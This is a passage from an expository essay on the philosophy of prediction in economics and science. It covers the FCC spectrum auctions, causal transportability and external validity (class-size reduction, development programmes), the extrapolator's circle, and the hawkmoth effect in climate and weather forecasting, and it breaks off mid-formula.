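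The model therefore suggests that first-price rules cause people to bid less than an item is worth to them. Alexandrova gives several reasons not to add "under the conditions that the model assumes". The assumptions may leave out something essential, such as software that works. They may also be stricter than necessary, since people who are not perfectly rational might lower their bids too. Some of the mathematical assumptions may not describe anything that could exist. And an auctioneer often can't check whether the assumptions hold, because companies keep their valuations secret.

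Alexandrova and Northcott describe three stages in applying an open formula. An investigator chooses the feature and the behaviour that interest her, fills in the conditions to get a definite causal hypothesis, and then confirms it by finding or building a real arrangement in which the feature causes the behaviour. She can get the conditions from anywhere, including experiments and practical experience, but the model does not guarantee that the resulting hypothesis is true, so she has to test it. By contrast, she could have carried the model's result over to the target if she had successfully corrected its assumptions, or if it had described a stable capacity.

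A model can do more than suggest a hypothesis, which a newspaper column could also do. It can show which rule to change and what to look for, and in the auction example it shows why bidders might respond to the change. This is a real contribution, though a much smaller one than a forecast.

### What auction theorists knew in 1993

The United States spectrum auctions are the main evidence in this debate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, long awarded most licences after hearings in which applicants argued that their plans would serve the public. Congress authorised lotteries in the 1980s and auctions in 1993. The economist Ronald Coase had proposed a market in 1959, but, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* (2020) notes, he did not specify how to run one.

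Auction rules were easy to get wrong. Alexandrova and Northcott describe second-price auctions that New Zealand held in the early 1990s with no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing because nobody else had bid. Second-price rules may encourage people to bid what a licence is worth to them, but they raise no money if there is only one bidder.

Theorists did have useful results about how particular rules affect bidding, including one about the *winner's curse*. Suppose a licence will earn $10 million for whoever owns it, and five companies estimate its value at $7, $8, $10, $12 and $13 million. The company with the highest estimate is likely to win and pay too much. Companies that know this will bid cautiously. In an open auction, they can learn something about their rivals' estimates from the bids, and so can afford to bid more. But open bidding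 also makes it easier for companies to collude and keep prices down. Theorists had identified both effects but could not determine which would be larger.

Licences that are worth more together raised a similar problem. A company that already serves Chicago may value Minneapolis more highly than a company that serves Atlanta does. If the FCC sold licences one at a time, bidders would have to guess what the later ones would cost. This was an argument for selling them all at once, but nobody knew whether bidders could keep track of so many sales. Whether to let companies bid for packages of licences depended on how much more the licences were worth together, which nobody knew either.

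No model covered the whole auction. Most models assumed a single item and perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, while the FCC had thousands of licences to sell to companies that had never taken part in such an auction. Theorists often could not solve models with more realistic assumptions. When they could, the results were sometimes discouraging, including proofs that no set of prices would balance supply and demand.

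For example, suppose one company would pay $10 million for two licences together but nothing for either alone, and another would pay $7 million for either but needs only one. If the two prices total less than $10 million, both companies want the cheaper licence. If they total more, the first company drops out and at least one licence goes unsold.

### How the designers tested the rules

Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology, worked on the auctions from the autumn of 1993. He and his colleagues ran small auctions in the laboratory and found effects that theorists had not predicted. When the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out, some stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. They did this more when they knew the rival was still bidding. Even when this information was officially hidden,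 a bidder in the same room might learn it from the click of a key or the blink of a screen.

Plott also found that the effect of a rule often depended on the other rules and on how the software implemented them. His team therefore had to test the rules and the software together, and repeat the tests after any significant change. Students first bid in auctions on the FCC's software, after being told how much each licence was worth to them. The researchers then paid the students to try to wreck the auction, for example by withdrawing and starting to bid again. Finally, a separate program repeated the FCC software's calculations to check them.

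In the final design, the FCC put all the licences in an auction on sale at once, and companies bid in rounds until nobody raised a bid on any licence. Companies could see the bids after each round. They bid for single licences, not packages, and lost some of their right to bid later if they were not active enough. Each new bid had to beat the last by between 5 and 20 per cent, depending on how busy the bidding was. The full rules filled more than 130 pages.

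Between 1994 and 1996, the FCC held seven auctions and sold several thousand licences. The winning bids totalled $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected, but companies did not pay all of it on time. NextWave, the largest winner in one of the 1996 auctions, filed for bankruptcy in 1998 owing most of the $4.7 billion it had bid. An experiment that ends when the bidding does can't test whether winners will pay.

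The FCC also wanted the licences to go to the companies that valued them most. Whether they did is harder to judge, but similar licences sold for similar prices, and companies resold few of them in the following years. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, describes further evidence from laboratory auctions, where experimenters knew what each licence was worth to each student and could check that the students who valued the licences most had won them. Prices in the real auction followed a similar path to those in the laboratory, which suggests that the right companies won there too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on the experimenters' guesses about what the licences were worth to real companies.

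### Whether theory predicted the success

John McMillan and Preston McAfee, two theorists who worked on the auctions, gave game theory most of the credit. They wrote that the FCC chose a new kind of auction because theorists predicted it would make bidding more competitive and match licences to companies better. *Fortune* magazine called the auctions the "most dramatic example of game theory's new power". McMillan admitted that theory has limits and that the choice of open bidding required judgement.

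Guala puts much more weight on the experiments, as do Alexandrova and Northcott. In their view, theorists supplied ideas for the design, but only tests of the complete package could justify relying on it. Alexandrova and Northcott also think the case counts against explaining the auction's success by capacities. If open bidding had a stable capacity to reduce the winner's curse, the designers could have relied on it in the new auction. Plott would not assume this, because nobody had tested how the winner's curse works when licences are worth more together.

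Cartwright could reply that auction rules have capacities that are very sensitive to their surroundings, or that economists haven't discovered them yet. Alexandrova accepts that such capacities may exist, but answers that designers could not use capacities they didn't know about. This answer seems sufficient when the aim is forecasting.

The experimentalists better explain what justified confidence in the final design. But they could test only designs that somebody had thought of, and Alexandrova and Northcott accept that the auctions would not have succeeded without modern auction theory. The designers had also settled on open bidding and ruled out packages before Plott's later experiments, so those tests could not show that these choices were better than the alternatives. The experiments still needed bridging assumptions, because students bidding for small rewards might not behave like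 companies with billions of dollars at stake. The FCC partly protected itself against this by keeping the right to intervene, for instance by speeding up the rounds.

### When to demand successful predictions

Northcott, in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, asks when a hypothesis need only fit past events and when it should have to predict future ones. If the dollar rises today, economists can explain it by interest rates, good manufacturing figures or political trouble abroad. All these explanations fit the rise, but few people will have forecast it.

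Northcott measures how strongly some evidence E favours a hypothesis H over a rival H* by the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | H*),

which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. If both imply that the dollar will rise, the ratio is 1 and the rise favours neither. If H gave the rise a probability of 80 per cent and H* gave it 20, the ratio is 4. The date of the evidence doesn't matter in itself. Predictions usually provide better tests because it is hard to find several rival hypotheses that all got the future right.

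Fitting the past can be enough if there is no plausible rival explanation. Northcott's example is the German hyperinflation of 1923, for which the rapid printing of money is the only serious explanation. It can also be enough if investigators find further evidence about the particular case or have run a controlled experiment. Otherwise, he thinks economists should demand successful predictions, even though these are hard to achieve. Forecasts of national income more than 18 months ahead, for example, do no better than assuming that growth will stay the same.

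By this standard, the success of the spectrum auctions is rather weak evidence that auction theory can predict how auctions will turn out. Theorists had one argument that open bidding would raise more money and another that it would raise less, so some of their models would also have fitted a failure. Plott's experiments are stronger evidence about the design, because he could change one rule at a time and see what happened.

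An economist can't usually experiment on a town before its minimum wage goes up. Northcott allows that detailed local knowledge might sometimes justify a forecast, such as that cheaper tickets will bring more people to a concert, but he would be much more confident if similar forecasts had succeeded there before. The economist could build up such a record by forecasting the effects of upcoming minimum wage rises in other towns and publishing her forecasts before the employment figures come out.

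## The view that a causal result transfers when the target is known well enough

The economist could also look at a town that has already raised its minimum wage. Suppose a careful study found that employers there cut no jobs. This result comes from a real place, so she doesn't have to assume that employers are perfectly rational. But employers in her own town, whom the study didn't cover, may have smaller profits or face tougher competition. A study has *internal validity* if its conclusion is right about the people it examined, and *external validity* if the conclusion also holds elsewhere.

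A study can have internal validity but lack external validity. Cartwright (2006), in *Well-Ordered Science*, borrows an example from Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher and sociologist of science. Randomised trials show that a fertiliser is safe and effective. Suppliers then send it, with instructions in English, to a distant country with steep slopes and no tradition of using fertiliser. Farmers spread 10 or 12 times the tested dose just before the heavy rains. The river becomes poisonous, animals die, and the crops are no better, even though nothing was wrong with the trials. Cartwright complained that philosophers could say little about external validity beyond truisms, such as that the people in a study should be representative of the people its results will be applied to.

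A more useful answer is that a causal result from one place supports a prediction about another if the forecaster knows that certain things are true of the second place. People who give this answer disagree about how much she needs to know, and about whether she could find it out without first learning the result there.

### Adjusting for a difference in age

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe that researchers often list "threats" to using their results elsewhere but rarely specify what would make such use legitimate. Researchers prefer, they write, to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl and Bareinboim want to replace the threats with licences, meaning explicit assumptions that would justify the transfer if true. They call a result *transportable* if researchers can combine an experiment in one population with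 observations of a second to work out the treatment's effect in the second.

In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. The simplest formula for this is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among people of age z when an experimenter gives them treatment x. The "do" distinguishes this from the probability of y among people who choose the treatment themselves, who may be sicker or richer than the rest. The star marks the second population, so P*(z) is the share of its people aged z. Σz means that we add up the results for every age. We can calculate the average effect in the second population the same way, by multiplying the average effect at each age by P*(z) and adding up the results.

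Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 10 points in young people and 30 in old people. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 20. In a town where 80 per cent of people are old, weighting the two effects by the town's age mix gives a predicted average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26.

The calculation assumes that young and old people in the town respond as their age groups did in the trial. The trial can't confirm this, because nobody from the town took part. The assumption would fail if, for example, most old people in the town also took another medicine that cut the treatment's average effect on them to 15 points.

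| | Effect in the young | Effect in the old | Share who are old | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| Town, if the assumption is true | 10 | 30 | 80% | 26 |
| Town, if the medicine interferes | 10 | 15 | 80% | 14 |

The age-adjusted forecast of 26 is then further from the truth than the original 20, even though the forecaster was right that age matters and right about the townspeople's ages.

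Pearl and Bareinboim use *selection diagrams* to show assumptions like this one. A researcher writes down the variables and draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. She then adds a square for each way the two places may differ, with an arrow to the variable it affects. In this example, a square points to age but none points to the health score, which means she is assuming that the same treatment given to people of the same age has the same results in both places. If every variable needed a square, she could not use the trial and would have to work out the effect from information about the town alone.

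The choice of z matters as well. Suppose nobody recorded people's ages, but the researchers know who is fluent in English. In the trial, all the old people were fluent and none of the young were, so the treatment appeared to add 30 points for fluent people and 10 for everyone else. In a second town, half the people are old. All the old people and three-fifths of the young are fluent, which makes 80 per cent of the town fluent. Using fluency as z gives a forecast of 26 again. The right answer is 20, because fluency makes no difference to how anyone responds and the ages are the same as in the trial. The researchers can't detect the mistake from the fluency figures, since 80 per cent would also be fluent in a town where 80 per cent were old and only old people were fluent. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result is transportable depends on causes and not just on statistics.

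In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), Bareinboim and Pearl solved the mathematical problem of deciding whether any formula will work for a given selection diagram. They have also shown that several studies together can sometimes support a conclusion about a new place when none of them could alone. These advances turn a vague worry about context into a definite list of things to measure. But the researcher has to supply the diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim accept that drawing one takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram of a single place.

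### Factors that help a cause to work

Cartwright doubts that people usually have this knowledge. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, argue that a policy hardly ever produces its result without *helping factors*, which are other conditions that must be present for it to work. For example, Mexico's Progresa programme, which required families to attend clinics, improved the welfare of poor rural families. A country that copies it will not get the same result if it has no clinics.

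Helping factors can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. Suppose a scheme teaches farmers to grow vegetables for sale. Families near a market gain £10 a week, and families far from one lose £5 because they have less time for other work. If 60 per cent of the families in the study live near a market, the average gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = £4 a week. In a region where only 20 per cent live near one, the same scheme costs families an average of £2 a week. The average gain in the study was real, but anyone who expected even a small average gain in the second region would be wrong.

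Pearl and Bareinboim's formula can handle this case, with distance from a market as z, so the two approaches are compatible. But the formula is for a researcher who already knows which factors matter, while Rol and Cartwright are thinking of one who doesn't, and who may not discover that markets matter until the scheme has failed. For the same reason, it would not be enough for that researcher to know that the training has a capacity to raise incomes.

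### Mothers and mothers-in-law

Rol and Cartwright's other explanation for failure is that researchers often describe the cause too concretely. In 1995, the World Bank began supporting a programme to reduce infant malnutrition in Bangladesh. It was modelled on one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and gave mothers nutrition advice and, where necessary, extra food. The results were disappointing. In these families, men usually did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided how to share out the food, so many mothers couldn't act on the advice.

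"Advising mothers improves infant nutrition" fairly described what happened in Tamil Nadu but did not hold in Bangladesh. A more abstract claim, that advising whoever controls the food improves infant nutrition, might well be true in both places. Abstraction can therefore help a causal result transfer, even though Cartwright's earlier work on lasers shows how much an abstract law leaves out. Rol and Cartwright give the further example of burning and rusting, which are both oxidation. Someone who knows only that oxidation has occurred can't tell whether to expect ashes or rust. Similarly, an official who knows that she should advise whoever controls the food still has to find out who that is.

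Another weakness of the abstract claim is that it was easier to find after the programme had failed. Before it began, the planners could have described the Tamil Nadu programme as advising women, advising parents, or advising people who can read, and they could not have learned from the original results which description to use. Rol and Cartwright accept that there is no sure method. They suggest starting with the details of the target and including people from several disciplines who know the local situation, such as an expert on family economics, who might have asked who does the shopping.

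A better description will not always make a policy work elsewhere, either. A British charity called Street (UK) copied schemes in Poland and other countries that lend to small groups of borrowers who are jointly responsible for each loan. It received £1.329 million and expected to help thousands of people, but it helped only hundreds. Groups were hard to form, and even poor people in Britain could borrow with credit cards. Describing group lending more abstractly would not have created a need for it. Rol and Cartwright also accept that some policies work for entirely local reasons, in which case no description of them will transfer to other places.

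### Small classes in Tennessee and California

Class size is a good test of these ideas because the original evidence was unusually strong. Between 1985 and 1989, researchers on Project STAR randomly assigned pupils and teachers in 79 Tennessee elementary schools to classes of different sizes. According to von Hippel, reducing classes from about 25 pupils to about 15 between kindergarten and third grade raised test scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 58th percentile. Class-size laws became especially popular after this result. Chingos (2012), in *Class size and student outcomes*, counts at least 24 states that have required or encouraged smaller classes.

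California passed its class-size law in July 1996, when its elementary classes were the largest in the country, averaging 29 pupils. The state offered schools $650 for each pupil from kindergarten through third grade in a class of 20 or fewer (Bohrnstedt and Stecher 2002, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California*). This cost about $1 billion in the first year and later about $1.6 billion a year. Nearly all first- and second-grade classes were small by the second year.

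Smaller classes need more teachers, and in three years the number in these grades rose 46 per cent, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share of teachers without full credentials rose from 1.8 per cent before the programme to 12.5 per cent in its second year. By 2000–01 it was more than one in five in schools with many poor or minority pupils. Schools also took rooms for the smaller classes from special education, music and childcare. The Tennessee schools in the experiment had been able to find suitable space, and WestEd, an education research organisation, notes that all their teachers were certified for the grades they taught. Qualified teachers and spare classrooms were probably helping factors, but a forecaster could easily have missed them because every school in the experiment had both.

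Good information about California in 1996 would not have been enough either. Before the law passed, more than 98 per cent of its teachers in these grades had full credentials. A forecaster who used this figure in the simplest transport formula, with credentials as z, would have expected almost all of Tennessee's gain. But that formula is valid only if the treatment does not affect z, and the policy changed who was teaching. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for such cases uses the value of z once the policy is in force. To use it, the forecaster would have had to predict how California would find nearly 29,000 extra teachers, a problem that did not arise in Tennessee's experiment, which covered only 79 schools.

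The evidence that California's small-class programme failed is weaker than people often suggest. Bohrnstedt and Stecher found in 1998 that third-graders in small classes scored slightly higher than those in large ones, and the difference was still there a year later. By 2001 almost every class was small, so no comparison group remained. Scores were rising across the state, but the gains did not match the number of years pupils had spent in small classes. The evaluators called their results inconclusive and did not conclude that small classes had no effect.

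A later study by Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin was more favourable. Class Size Matters (2015), a group that campaigns for smaller classes, quotes the study's conclusion that the programme raised achievement in the early grades for all demographic groups, and that there was little support for the idea that hiring so many teachers had lastingly harmed the quality of instruction. EdNC's *Class size debate* emphasises the study's finding that experienced teachers left poor schools for richer areas. Bohrnstedt and Stecher found that such movement was modest. The share of first-grade teachers who had changed schools rose from about 7 per cent in the year before the programme to 11 per cent in its first year, and had fallen to 5 per cent by 1999–2000.

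A rough calculation also suggests that missing credentials can't explain much of any shortfall by themselves. Suppose small classes raise scores by 0.2 standard deviations when the teacher has full credentials and have no effect otherwise. The rise in uncredentialed teachers from 1.8 to 12.5 per cent would then reduce the average gain only from 0.196 to 0.175. To explain a large shortfall, the new teachers would have had to do considerable harm to their pupils, or their inexperience would have had to matter more than their lack of credentials. California may also have failed to copy the treatment, since its new classes of 20 were midway in size between Tennessee's small and ordinary classes.

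The effect does seem to have carried over to New York City. Class Size Matters' *Class Size Reduction Research* quotes the economist Michael Gilraine, who estimated that between 2008 and 2013 cutting classes by four pupils raised mathematics scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation and English scores by about a seventh. He considered these gains similar to Project STAR's. The three places together show that Tennessee's result was relevant elsewhere but did not determine how large the benefit would be. A researcher named Graue, who had seen small classes taught in former locker rooms, made the point about helping factors in the Bangor Daily News: "Class-size reduction alone will only get fewer children in a class."

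### The extrapolator's circle

A forecaster could find out whether old people in her town respond as those in the trial did by treating some of them, but she would then have learned the effect from the town itself and would not need the trial. More generally, she can justify transferring a causal result only if she knows how the cause works in the target, and if she knows that, the original study seems redundant. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this problem in 1996, and the philosopher Daniel Steel discussed it as the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

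Steel answers that a researcher needs to know only part of how the target works. In his method, *comparative process tracing*, she first works out the mechanism in a place or species she can study thoroughly, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. If she can check a late stage that every effect of the cause must pass through, she can often skip the earlier ones.

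His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by a mould that grows on food. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out the reasoning. Aflatoxin causes cancer in several kinds of animal, but some are much more sensitive than others because their bodies process it differently. People who had eaten it had high rates of liver cancer. Many of them also had hepatitis B, though, which is a major cause of the same cancer. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether aflatoxin works in humans as it does in the sensitive animals. The mechanism in animals can be written as a chain:

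C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to aflatoxin, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are stages in how the body processes it. Suppose humans are most likely to differ from the animals at Z and E. If changes in exposure produce the expected changes at E in humans, then any differences at the earlier stages X, A, Z or B have not stopped the process. Researchers could study parts of the process in human cells without causing cancer in anyone.

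This is a good answer for aflatoxin, though Julian Reiss has questioned whether the researchers escaped the circle even there. The method also depends on E being a stage that every effect must pass through, in humans as well as in animals. If humans had a second route from aflatoxin to cancer, finding nothing at E would not show that aflatoxin was safe for them. And a positive result shows only that aflatoxin can cause cancer in humans, whereas a health official may need to know how many cases it will cause.

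Khosrowi's further criticism matters more for forecasting. Aflatoxin researchers wanted to explain cancers that had already occurred in people who had eaten the poison. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody in the target has yet received the treatment. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people use them to catch fish. If the second region has never had bed nets, its statistics can't show how people there would use them.

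Khosrowi suggests asking people in the target region. Those who would use the nets for fishing may admit it, and local experts may know of customs that would interfere. Researchers could also catch mosquitoes there and test whether the insecticide kills them. None of this measures the effect of the nets on malaria, so it avoids the extrapolator's circle. But Khosrowi recognises that people may misjudge their own behaviour or tell researchers what will get them free nets, and that such evidence can't by itself show how large the effect will be. Researchers would use it to support the assumption that the two regions are alike in the ways that matter, and then calculate the size of the effect with a transport formula.

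The circle also looks less serious because evidence comes in degrees. Khosrowi thinks that testing the treatment in the target would make the original study redundant, which is true of a large test but not necessarily of a small one. Suppose that health scores in the town have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the forecaster gives the treatment to 50 people and compares them with 50 others. Her estimate of the effect will have a standard error of 40 × √(2/50) = 8 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish an effect of 26 from one of 20, but it would probably reveal a treatment that did nothing in the town. She would still need the larger original study to get a precise figure, and the small test would give her some reason to trust that figure.

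How much she needs to find out depends on what she wants to predict. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's successful extrapolation*, argues that some extrapolations are much harder than others, and that different kinds call for different strategies. For instance, she needs to know much less to forecast that the treatment will do some good in the town than to forecast an effect of 26 points.

### Theories between laws and cases

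All these methods require the forecaster to decide which differences to look for, and two towns differ in countless ways. A universal law of nature is too general to show her that credentials matter to class size, and a report on one school is too specific. Cartwright (2020), in *Middle-range theory*, thinks most of the useful knowledge lies between these levels. A middle-range theory explains a limited range of events without claiming to cover everything in its field. The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the term in the 1940s.

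Cartwright's main example is the theory that democracies do not go to war with each other. It applies to many pairs of countries, but it is not a theory of all conflict. She calls democracy a *marker*, a feature that helps people recognise the systems in which a causal process, here the one that leads from tension to war, will or will not occur. The underlying structure, which she regards as a nomological machine, determines whether the process occurs. Democracy is a useful marker because it is usually easier to find out whether a country holds elections than to examine everything that might restrain its government.

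Cartwright contrasts this with the claim, common in government and charity reports, that a policy "works". She argues that a randomised trial can establish at most that the policy produced its result for somebody in the study. One charity claims that deworming in schools can improve children's health and education for less than 50 cents per child a year. The charity presumably means children in places where worms are common. That condition is a simple piece of middle-range knowledge, and an official in a new district who knows it can first check whether worms are common there.

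Cartwright discusses a more ambitious example in *Well-Ordered Science*. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot found that British civil servants of lower rank had worse health, and he suggests that the same is true wherever low status brings isolation and the stress of facing high demands with little control. His evidence also includes experiments on monkeys, comparisons between Canadian provinces, and changes in Russian men's health after the end of socialism. This variety helps because anything peculiar to civil servants is unlikely to affect monkeys too. But Cartwright points out that nobody has a good general method for combining such different kinds of evidence and weighing them.

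Some middle-range theories come in pairs that describe opposite effects. The memory of a wonderful holiday may make someone happier because it is pleasant, or less happy because ordinary life seems dull by comparison. The philosopher Jon Elster, who collected such pairs, thinks they help to explain behaviour but can't predict it. Cartwright defends their use in explanation, provided a network of other research supports it. A forecaster must also know which effect will be stronger. Auction theorists had the same problem when they knew that open bidding would both reduce the winner's curse and make collusion easier.

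For the economist, a useful middle-range theory might be that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs where workers have little choice of employer. This fills the blank in Alexandrova's open formula with a kind of town, and the economist can check whether hers is of that kind before wages go up. She could count the employers within commuting distance and ask how often workers move between them. If there are only two or three and hardly anyone moves, she has a reason to expect the result from the other town to hold in hers, provided that workers in the other town had just as little choice.

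## Whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct forecast

Workers in the economist's town will have at least slightly more or less choice of employer than workers in the town she studied, so she has to assume that a slight difference between towns changes the result only slightly. The engineer and the clockmaker make the same assumption about their equations. The assumption holds for a pendulum but is false for some other systems.

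A forecaster can be wrong about the state a system starts in or about how it changes. Errors in the starting state matter most in *chaotic* systems, where small differences grow quickly. The forecaster can allow for these errors by running her model many times from slightly different starting states that all fit her measurements. If it rains in 30 runs out of 100, she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Meteorologists call this an *ensemble* forecast.

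*Structural model error* occurs when a model's equations have the wrong form. An ensemble doesn't reveal it, because every run uses the same faulty equations, so the runs may agree closely and all be wrong.

### Fish in a pond

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use an imaginary fish pond to find out how much harm a small structural error can do. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster models the change from one week to the next with the *logistic map*:

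rₜ₊₁ = 4rₜ(1 − rₜ).

A larger population has more young, but crowding reduces the next generation. The true rule for the pond is slightly different:

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)4rₜ(1 − rₜ) + ε(16/5)(rₜ − 2rₜ³ + rₜ⁴),

where ε is 0.1. If u stands for rₜ(1 − rₜ), the true rule simplifies to 3.92u + 0.32u², and the model is 4u. Starting from the same density, the two never differ by more than 0.005 after one week, which is half of one per cent of the pond's capacity.

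Suppose the forecaster knows that the density today is exactly 0.3. The rules then give these densities:

| Week | Model | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.905 |

The forecast stays within 0.003 of the true value for four weeks. By week 11, it puts the pond at a sixth of its capacity when the pond is actually nine-tenths full, even though the starting figure was exact.

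Frigg and his colleagues then compared two forecasters, one with the true rule and one with the model, neither of whom knew the exact starting density. Both started from the same 1,024 possible densities and calculated the probability that the density would later fall in each of 32 equal ranges. Their probabilities were similar after two weeks and after four, but hardly overlapped after eight. By then, the forecaster with the true rule still had useful probabilities, but the one with the model gave an extremely low probability to what actually happened.

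This might have been an unlucky start, so they repeated the calculation from 2,048 randomly chosen ones. They measured the disagreement by the *relative entropy*,

S = Σ p ln(p / q),

where p is the model's probability for a range, q is the true probability, and Σ means adding up over all the ranges. S is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If a model gives two outcomes 50 per cent each and the true figures are 90 and 10, S is about 0.5. After eight weeks, S was 7 or more in almost half of the cases, and the model's probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter.

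The climate scientist Erica Thompson named this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect in chaotic systems. Thompson and Smith's *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* describes it as sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure, whereas the butterfly effect is sensitivity to the starting state.

### The bookmaker who trusted the model

The model did well for four weeks, so its owner opens a casino that takes bets on the range that will contain the density four weeks later. He sets his odds at one divided by the model's probability, so a winning £1 bet on an event with a probability of 25 per cent pays £4. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each. Each always stakes a tenth of his money, one on ranges that the model makes more than 50 per cent likely, another on those between 25 and 50 per cent, and so on down to the least likely.

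After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money, and the other two had lost everything. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and tried the 2,048 different starts. Most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

Probabilities that look nearly right can lose the casino a lot of money because a £1 bet returns q/p pounds on average, where p is the casino's probability and q the true one. If p is 50 per cent and q is 54 per cent, the average return is £1.08. If p is 1 per cent and q is 5 per cent, the error is still four percentage points, but the average return is £5. A range that only one of the 1,024 runs reached would have odds of 1,024 to one, so a £100 bet on it could cost the casino a tenth of its capital in one round.

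The bookmaker can protect himself by never using a probability below some minimum. Two gamblers still made money when the minimum was 5 per cent, but none did when it was 20 per cent. However, the bookmaker's figures are then no longer probabilities. With a 20 per cent minimum, if he rates an event at 95 per cent, he must rate its opposite at 20, and the two add up to 115. Frigg and his colleagues accept that nobody has worked out how to make decisions with such numbers. Still, the exercise is a good argument against relying on a model to estimate the chance of a rare event.

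### From the pond to the climate

The argument was aimed at UKCP09, a set of official British climate projections published in 2009. They gave probabilities for local weather as far ahead as the 2090s, including the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Climate models are nonlinear and have known structural errors, so Frigg and his colleagues think people who treat these figures as real probabilities could be in the bookmaker's position. They don't doubt that humans are warming the climate, since the evidence for that comes from basic physics and observation. In *Climate Change*, Frigg adds that the limits of prediction are no excuse for inaction.

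One pond can't show that climate models behave the same way, so Frigg and his colleagues use *structural stability* to make the argument general. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. The American mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some unstable systems have no stable system near them. Some conditions guarantee stability, but nobody has shown that the systems forecasters care about meet them. Frigg and his colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first argue that it is stable. They admit they have no rigorous proof that unstable systems make probability forecasts diverge as they did in the pond.

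The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg has written several replies to the argument with different colleagues. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) contrast a reading on which the argument concerns only detailed projections, such as the London one, with a reading on which it threatens much of climate science. In a companion article, *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) describe it as an argument by analogy, which fails wherever climate models differ from the pond in a relevant way. One difference is that climate scientists often want to forecast an average over decades, while the bookmaker needed the density of fish in a particular week.

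*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg 2019) argues that the known theorems don't show that small changes in a model's structure commonly ruin a forecast faster than ordinary chaos would. A model is structurally unstable if some small change in its equations would alter the character of the motion. This doesn't imply that most small changes would do so, or that the forecast will fail soon enough to matter. An ideal pendulum is structurally unstable, because the slightest friction makes its swings die away, but a clockmaker can still ignore friction when she forecasts the next ten swings.

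They also think that the largest error in one step is a poor measure of how close a model is to the truth. Suppose a reservoir loses 0.1 per cent of its water a day through a leak, and its managers have left the leak out of their model. Their forecast for tomorrow will be excellent, but after a year, with no other changes, 31 per cent of the water will have gone. Few people would call this a nearly correct model for planning a year ahead. The example also supports Dethier's argument, in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, that chaos-like behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for small mistakes about a system's dynamics to cause errors. It isn't necessary, because the reservoir forecast goes badly wrong without it. Nor does chaos always prevent good forecasts, since anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January, even though the weather is chaotic.

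Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle. This version is hard to refute but less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know whether the limit is four weeks or four hundred years away. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, raises the related question of what such abstract, qualitative mathematics can contribute to projects with mainly quantitative aims.

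Winsberg and his colleagues seem right that the pond example does not show how far ahead a climate model can be trusted. But their replies don't establish that the probabilities for London in 2080 are reliable. That needs a separate argument, and agreement among runs of the same model is weak support for it. Thompson and Smith recommend that modellers openly state their own judgement of how the model relates to the real system, which would at least show users which parts of a forecast are calculation and which are opinion.

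### What weather forecasters do about it

Weather models have structural errors too. They divide the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide, so they can't represent small clouds individually and have to estimate their combined effect. The atmosphere is also chaotic. If the pond example applied to the atmosphere, we would expect weather forecasts to be poor.

Weather forecasts are one of the great successes of applied physics. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The gains came from better observations and faster computers as well as better models.

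Forecasters also stop the errors from building up. Several times a day, they combine the model's latest short forecast with new measurements and start again from the result. In the simplest case, the new estimate of a temperature is

estimate = forecast + K(measurement − forecast),

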